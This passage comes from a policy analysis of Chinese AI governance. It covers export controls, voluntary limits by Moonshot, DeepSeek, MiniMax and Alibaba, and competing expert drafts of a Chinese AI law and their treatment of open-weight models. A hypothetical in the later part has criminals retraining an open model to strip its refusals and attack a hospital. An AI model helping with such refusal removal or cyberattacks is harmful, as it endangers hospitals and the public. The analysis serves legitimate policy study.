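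Some observers see the controls mainly as leverage over the United States. Rong describes the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), complains that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. Cui expects the list to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. The commerce ministry denies that the list targets any particular country.

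The timing of diplomacy between China and the United States fits this reading. In late September, less than three weeks before the announcement, Caixin reported that the two countries had agreed on matching tariff cuts and a dialogue on AI. A government entering talks about technology might well want a restriction it can offer to relax.

But open models would give China little leverage in those talks. Two congressional committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so their leaders would be unlikely to make concessions to get new ones. American companies that save money by using Qwen would care more about losing access to new models, but the automatic licences are meant to let such releases continue. China's technology for solar panels and new drugs may give it more leverage in Washington.

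The controls might help China more in its relations with other countries. According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry promises extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. This gives countries a practical reason to join the new body and rewards existing members. It also ties openness to membership, unlike a model that anyone can download freely.

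All three readings could be partly right, because the ministries may not have settled on one purpose. On the evidence up to early December, the controls are a formality for open releases, though officials could use them to restrict such releases. They don't yet provide the check that the filing exemption leaves out, since a developer could comply with every step and still publish a model that nobody had tested for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

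### What companies have held back themselves

Several developers set their own limits on models during the same months. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

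So the new model gained 48 points with the removal and would have gained 57.5 without it, which means Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. This is not surprising, since a model that is good at reading and repairing code can work out a lot about breaking it. A score on one test can't show how much the removal would slow a real attacker, who also needs to find a target and avoid detection.

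Removing dangerous material from the training data is a better safeguard for an open-weight model than refusals, which users can easily undo. But much of the material that would help with cyberattacks is on public websites. An attacker with some skill could train the model on it, or let the model look it up while it works.

Outsiders can test the 81 percent figure because Moonshot published the weights, but to test the 90.5 percent figure they would need a version of the model trained on the missing material. They therefore have to rely on Moonshot's word for the size of the reduction.

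DeepSeek took a broader step in December with a policy on systemic, or large-scale, risk. The policy has four categories of risk and sets conditions a model must meet before release, a notable change for the company that gave R1 away. 程 describes three tiers in a report headlined with the claim that not every model can be open source.

The policy resembles those Zhang and colleagues recommended a year earlier. It goes further than the 2024 industry pledge, which didn't tie release to safety assessment results. Its value depends on who runs the tests, whether DeepSeek publishes the results this time, and whether anyone outside the company can object to a decision.

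Open weights would make it easier to check some of DeepSeek's decisions. If the company publishes a model after finding that it meets the conditions, CAISI, Fangcun or a university can run its own tests on the same weights. They can't do this for a model that DeepSeek keeps closed. Outsiders could therefore catch the release of a model that didn't meet the conditions, but would struggle to tell whether the company withheld a model for safety or to make money.

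MiniMax's restricted release of M4 raises the same doubt. The company already had commercial reasons to control its models, since the licence for M3 required large businesses to sign a separate agreement. Export rules are a less likely explanation, because MiniMax had just registered some upcoming models for open release. Limiting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, whatever the company's reason. But a company that limits access for commercial reasons may lift the limit when it finds a more profitable way to sell.

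Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max looks even more like a business choice. The company launched the model in mid-November, one month after the announcement. Under the draft, it can sell access through its own cloud without an export licence. Tencent would have a similar choice with its work agents, which it could offer abroad as an online service without exporting the underlying technology. The rules thus slightly favour hosted services over open releases, but a licence that takes almost no time to get is unlikely to change many decisions.

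It is hard to tell whether officials influenced any of this. Some large developers took part in the summer talks, and the commerce ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing its draft. The draft published on 16 October can't explain Moonshot's choice of training data, because Moonshot launched the finished model only a week later, but earlier conversations with officials could. DeepSeek may be more open to influence than Moonshot because the state owns part of it.

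None of this is evidence of an order, since a company that expects tighter rules has good reason to act before they arrive. The companies may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers, who had read the British and American findings about Kimi K3. As long as the limits are voluntary, the companies can loosen them if a competitor publishes a stronger model.

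## 2023 to 2026: The comprehensive AI law that has yet to be passed

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, China's State Council announced that it would work on an Artificial Intelligence Law. According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, this was a sign that the government was thinking about AI more holistically, beyond rules for chatbots. More than three years later, the government has published neither a law nor an official draft.

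| Year | State Council's plan | Legislature's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lists a draft AI law for submission to the legislature | |
| 2024 | Lists it again | Lists projects on the healthy development of AI for preparatory work |
| 2025 | Drops the draft law; promises to advance legislation for AI's sound development | Departments to research and draft promptly; deliberation "as appropriate" |
| 2026 | Promises to accelerate *comprehensive* legislation | Same wording as in 2025 |

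The change in 2025 was a surprise because, according to Wang and colleagues, the science ministry had confirmed as recently as August 2024 that the draft was on the State Council's agenda. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025), Zhang Linghan denied that the law had become less urgent. She pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and a revision of the Company Law had also been missing from some annual plans and still passed. Her examples show that a dropped law can still pass, but they don't explain why this one was dropped. Zhang also led one of the two main unofficial drafts, so she has some reason to be optimistic.

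Official language about an AI law became more ambitious in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The State Council's legislative plan followed in May, but it was firmer about other laws than about AI. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council undertook to submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law and was preparing to submit a law on cybercrime, but promised only to speed up work on AI legislation.

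On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reported. Wang also promised further rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang was speaking at a press conference about the five-year plan, which runs until 2030, so the promise could refer to any part of that period.

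None of these statements gives a date for a draft or a vote. A bill normally needs three readings, so a law almost certainly won't pass in 2026. Official sources don't provide a basis for predicting whether one will pass in 2027.

### The Model AI Law: permits for a list of risky activities

Chinese officials sometimes use unofficial drafts, so these deserve attention in the meantime. Wang and colleagues note that scholars did much to shape the Personal Information Protection Law. The two main AI drafts also come from people who know the existing system well. Zhou Hui, the first-named author of the Model AI Law, and Zhang Linghan both co-wrote the *Science* paper on the six pillars. Yue Zhu, who led that paper, is one of 30 named authors on the Model AI Law's latest version. The paper defends China's patchwork of rules to readers abroad but also calls for a consolidated law, which is consistent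 with these scholars' proposals to replace much of the patchwork.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published version 1.0 of a model AI law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation. Article 12 would put a National AI Office in charge of both developing and managing AI, so that a company would have one main regulator instead of several. The office would also draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. Those not on the list would need only a filing (Article 23).

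The permit is much stricter than today's chatbot filing. A company needs it before starting research and development, not just before launch (Article 24). The applicant must be a Chinese legal entity run by a Chinese citizen, with safety specialists, an ethics review system and an emergency plan (Article 25). The office has 10 working days for a first check, then 45 days to decide, which it can extend by 10. If it refuses, it must give written reasons (Article 27). Developing a listed product without a permit could cost a company up to 4 percent of its previous year's revenue (Article 63).

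By contrast, a provider whose product is not on the list would file within 10 working days after launching it (Article 44). Most chatbots would reach the public sooner than they do now, unless the office put them on the list. The provider would still have to test its product for security before release (Article 33).

The draft law does not include the list. Under Article 23, the office must consider AI's economic importance and the harm that could follow from an attack or illegal use, and under Article 73 it must publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. The office could list models that find and exploit software flaws on their own if it is worried about cyberattacks, or list popular chatbots and leave out the hacking models if it is worried about public opinion.

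Article 43 places extra duties on developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on. Developers must manage risks to national security and the public, set rules for the model's use, and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also have an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish an annual report on social responsibility. The supervisory body could make it harder for a company to hide a bad test result, although the article does not give it the power to stop a release.

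### How the Model AI Law became friendlier to open source

Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms and communities (Article 16), but it has no exemptions for open models and no general exemption for research. A university would need a permit to train a listed model, and so would lose one of the freedoms that Zhu and colleagues praise.

Version 2.0 of the model law came out in April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). They added provisions on open source and intellectual property, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported. Version 3.0 followed in June 2025 and kept the negative list. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary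 by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI.

Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, quotes the main provisions on open models in version 3.0:

- **Definition (Article 90(b)):** the developer must release the weights under an open-source licence. Depending on the technology, it must also disclose training data, full descriptions of the parameters, or safety documents.
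- **Liability (Article 83):** someone who gives away "certain code modules" and clearly discloses their functions and risks is not liable. Someone who gives away a whole AI system can have their liability reduced or waived if they follow national standards for managing its risks.
- **Copyright (Article 21):** developers of open foundation models may train on legally obtained works without permission or payment, unless the copyright holder has explicitly refused.
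- **Money (Articles 25 and 26):** public bodies should buy open-source products that meet national standards, and developers get tax deductions for research.

None of these provisions waives the permit requirement. A developer of a listed model could receive a tax deduction for building it but would still need the office's approval to start.

The Model AI Law shows what a group of scholars wants, and the government hasn't adopted it, so Kazeeva goes too far in concluding that China aims to create a highly favourable legal regime for open models. Her comparison with Europe is useful, though. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences without defining them precisely, and she finds that the exemption has little practical value. Article 90(b) of the Model AI Law is at least an attempt at a definition, but developers would have to guess how much training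 data to disclose.

The copyright rule may unintentionally reward developers for publishing a model's weights even when keeping them closed would be safer. Developers who publish the weights could avoid paying for data, regardless of what the model can do. The exception would be works that carry a notice forbidding AI training, which would presumably be binding under Article 21. Some Chinese books now carry such a notice, according to the *Procuratorate Daily*.

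### The Scholars' Draft: stricter rules for "critical AI"

In March 2024, seven experts led by Zhang Linghan, most of whom teach law, published a rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Under it, existing ministries would supervise AI in their own fields (Article 59) and a national mechanism would coordinate them (Article 58), with no new national office.

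Article 42 would require every developer and provider to assess security risks before offering a product. The assessment would cover discrimination, effects on the public and individuals, ethics review, and whether the safeguards suit the level of risk. A company could do the assessment itself and would have to keep the report for three years, but the article doesn't require it to send the report to anyone.

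Tougher rules apply to "critical AI". Article 50 includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Once officials notify a provider that its AI is critical, it has seven working days to register (Article 53). Developers and providers must also:

- set up a safety department and name a person responsible (Article 52);
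- assess the risks at least once a year and report to the authorities (Article 54);
- prepare an emergency plan (Article 56).

Officials, for their part, would carry out random inspections and tests (Article 62).

Article 77 comes closest to a duty on frontier safety. Developers of "general AI" must regularly assess its safety, report the results, and use techniques such as value alignment, which means training a system to act on human values. Article 94 defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields, so the duty arguably covers today's large language models, not only future superhuman systems.

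Article 24 lets any AI developer train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the purpose differs from the works' original one and the use doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Model AI Law limits this benefit to open models. Under Article 24, the developer must conspicuously mark the source of the data, which is easy for a few licensed archives but very hard for trillions of words from the web.

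Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft exempts scientific research on AI and "free and open-source AI" from the law entirely. On a plain reading, someone who releases the world's most capable model as free and open-source AI would have no duties under the draft, not even those for critical and general AI. The research exemption could also cover a model that is still in the laboratory, where a loss of control might begin.

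Wang and colleagues contrast a centralised, precautionary Model AI Law with a flexible, tiered Scholars' Draft. All five are also credited on version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, so they had no obvious reason to favour the Scholars' Draft. Their description fits hosted services well, but the Scholars' Draft isn't really tiered for open models, because a free release falls outside every tier.

### One release, one cyberattack

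Suppose a company in Chengdu trains a powerful coding model and publishes its weights free of charge, without offering a chatbot. Criminals later retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The attackers are liable under either draft, but they may be abroad or have no money, so the hospital also wants to sue the company.

| Draft | Before release | The company's liability |
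|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, model on the negative list | Permit before development begins | Liable if it breached its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault; version 3.0 can reduce or waive this |
| Model AI Law, model not on the list | Security testing and risk management; filing comes after release | The same |
| Scholars' Draft, free release | Nothing under this law | Outside this law; ordinary fault rules apply |
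| Scholars' Draft, licence that charges large businesses | Own risk assessment; possibly duties for critical and general AI | Probably escapes joint liability with the attackers |

Under Article 66 of version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, the hospital would first have to show that the company had failed in a duty, such as testing the model before release. The company would then have to prove that it was not at fault, which would help the hospital because the company holds the test records. Under version 3.0, the company could reply that it had given the model away and followed national standards. If the judge agreed, the hospital might get little or no compensation.

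After the attack, the Chengdu company would be unable to carry out some of the duties. Article 34 requires developers to suspend or take down a product while a security problem remains unresolved. The company could delete its download page, but it could not take down the copy the criminals already had.

Under the Scholars' Draft, if the developer released the model for free, the hospital would have to rely on ordinary civil law and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion, which generally requires it to prove fault. The opinion already has a provision similar to the first half of Article 83 of the Model AI Law. According to Beijing News, judges may find a developer not liable if it provided some code modules free under an open-source arrangement and disclosed their functions and security risks. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told CCTV that this is because such developers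 charge nothing and can't control how others use the code. But a complete set of weights is much more than "some code modules", so a judge could reasonably decide that the exemption doesn't cover it.

The answer may change if the company's licence requires large businesses to pay, as Kimi K3's does. The model might then be open-source but not *free*, and Article 95 would no longer exclude it. In that case, the company would have to assess the risks before release, and officials might later classify the model as critical AI. Article 90 would still help the company in court. It makes the provider of a foundation model jointly liable if the provider knew or should have known about illegal use and did nothing, but it exempts open-source models.

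The hospital could instead try Article 85, which makes providers of critical AI prove they were not at fault. The company would probably have the better argument, because Article 90 deals specifically with foundation models. But the Scholars' Draft doesn't define "open source", so the two sides might argue at length about whether the licence qualifies.

### One law or many rules

Most Chinese legal scholars in this debate want an AI law eventually but differ mainly over when to pass it and how much to put in it. The editor's note to Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium with drafters of both texts, said the mainstream academic view was that legislation should move faster, but acknowledged serious disagreement about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

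The case for waiting rests on what Chinese lawyers call *xiao kuai ling* (小快灵) legislation, meaning small, fast and targeted rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this approach in *Legal Daily* in July 2026. AI in a hospital and AI in a car raise different problems, so separate rules can be precise where a single law might be vague. Legislators can also learn from court cases and local experiments.

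Regulators can also enforce narrower rules. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator began investigating three generative AI companies for resuming services it had ordered offline. Geopolitechs describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of its kind under the rules on generative AI and deepfakes.

Zhi would pass a comprehensive law once legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the current rules work. These conditions are sensible, but legislators may never meet the first because the technology changes every few months. The experts in the *Procuratorate Daily* article describe this as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to regulate early on, when its dangers are hard to foresee, but very hard to regulate by the time they are clear. Open weights make the dilemma worse because a late law can't recall weights that have already been released.

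Supporters of a single statute worry about gaps and duplication. Wang Yi, also at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that scattered rules without a common purpose produce both. Quan Heng, a member of the legislature from Shanghai, has complained that existing national laws each deal with a single element, such as data, while local rules rank too low to govern AI that operates across regions. Quan proposed sorting AI into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk uses, much as the European Union does. Geopolitechs considers it unlikely that China will adopt anything so similar to the European law, and expects something between a full code and the current scattered rules.

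Ministry rules can't settle some legal questions about AI, including whether training a model infringes copyright. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in the *Procuratorate Daily*, explains that courts can use the Interim Measures to judge how careful a company should have been. But because the measures are only ministry rules, they can't serve as the direct legal basis for deciding infringement. However quickly the CAC works, resolving that question requires a change in the Copyright Law or guidance from the top court, which declined to settle it in September.

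Four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, released their own expert draft of the law in October 2026. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said it responded to companies' objections about duplicated compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures and heavy burdens on small businesses. It also addresses training on illustrators' work, responsibility for wrong answers, and help for victims of deepfakes. Merging duplicate filings would save money without making anyone less safe. Cutting pre-launch procedures could be riskier, depending on which ones are cut, because the most important test of an open model has to happen before anyone downloads it.

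The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest. Zhang Linghan, who defends small rules, also argues that liability and the structure of governance need a unified law. Zhi wants to move safety assessment and algorithm filing from ministry rules into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years. Dai Xin of Peking University wants the statute to set out who can make which decisions, and by what procedure, while leaving companies room to experiment. This seems the most practical approach, since the power to stop a release should be stable and public, while the tests used to justify stopping one will need frequent revision. The State Council's 2026 plan also combines a comprehensive law with separate rules on data, algorithms and particular uses.

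### The clauses that would matter most

Excluding open models from an AI law would not fully protect them. Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft would exempt them from that law's duties, but ministries could still act against them under the Cybersecurity Law or export controls. Firm protection would need a clause allowing developers to publish weights unless a named authority objects on listed grounds before a deadline, with a right to appeal any objection.

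The Model AI Law already contains some of these guarantees, including time limits and written reasons for refusing a permit. But under Article 52 of version 1.0, the result of a national security review is final. If officials could use that review against any strong model, the other guarantees would do little to protect the developers of such models, who need them most.

The definition of open source matters almost as much. A rule limited to *free* models might leave out Kimi K3. A rule that required developers to publish their training data might leave out nearly every leading Chinese model, because developers keep that data private.

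Safety duties would bind frontier developers only if the law covered the publication of weights and required tests beforehand. The Scholars' Draft doesn't cover publication when the model is free. Its threshold for critical AI also depends partly on how widely a model is used, which nobody knows at release, and registration begins only after an official notice. The Model AI Law could do better if its negative list named dangerous abilities, but a permit granted before training can't rest on tests of the finished model, so the office would need to make a second decision before release, based on tests of that model with its refusals removed.

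Neither draft specifies the tests, leaving the details to national rules or standards. The current filing standard has no category for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the standards behind Article 83 had the same gap, the Chengdu company could have its liability waived without checking whether its model could attack a hospital. If they required that check, the article would give developers a strong financial reason to do it properly.

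Fines are less of a problem. Both drafts allow fines of up to 50 million yuan for serious violations, or 4 percent of annual revenue under the Model AI Law and 5 percent under the Scholars' Draft. That is at least five times the maximum for prohibited content under the amended Cybersecurity Law. A large developer would take a fine of that size seriously, but only if the law imposed duties that it could be fined for violating.
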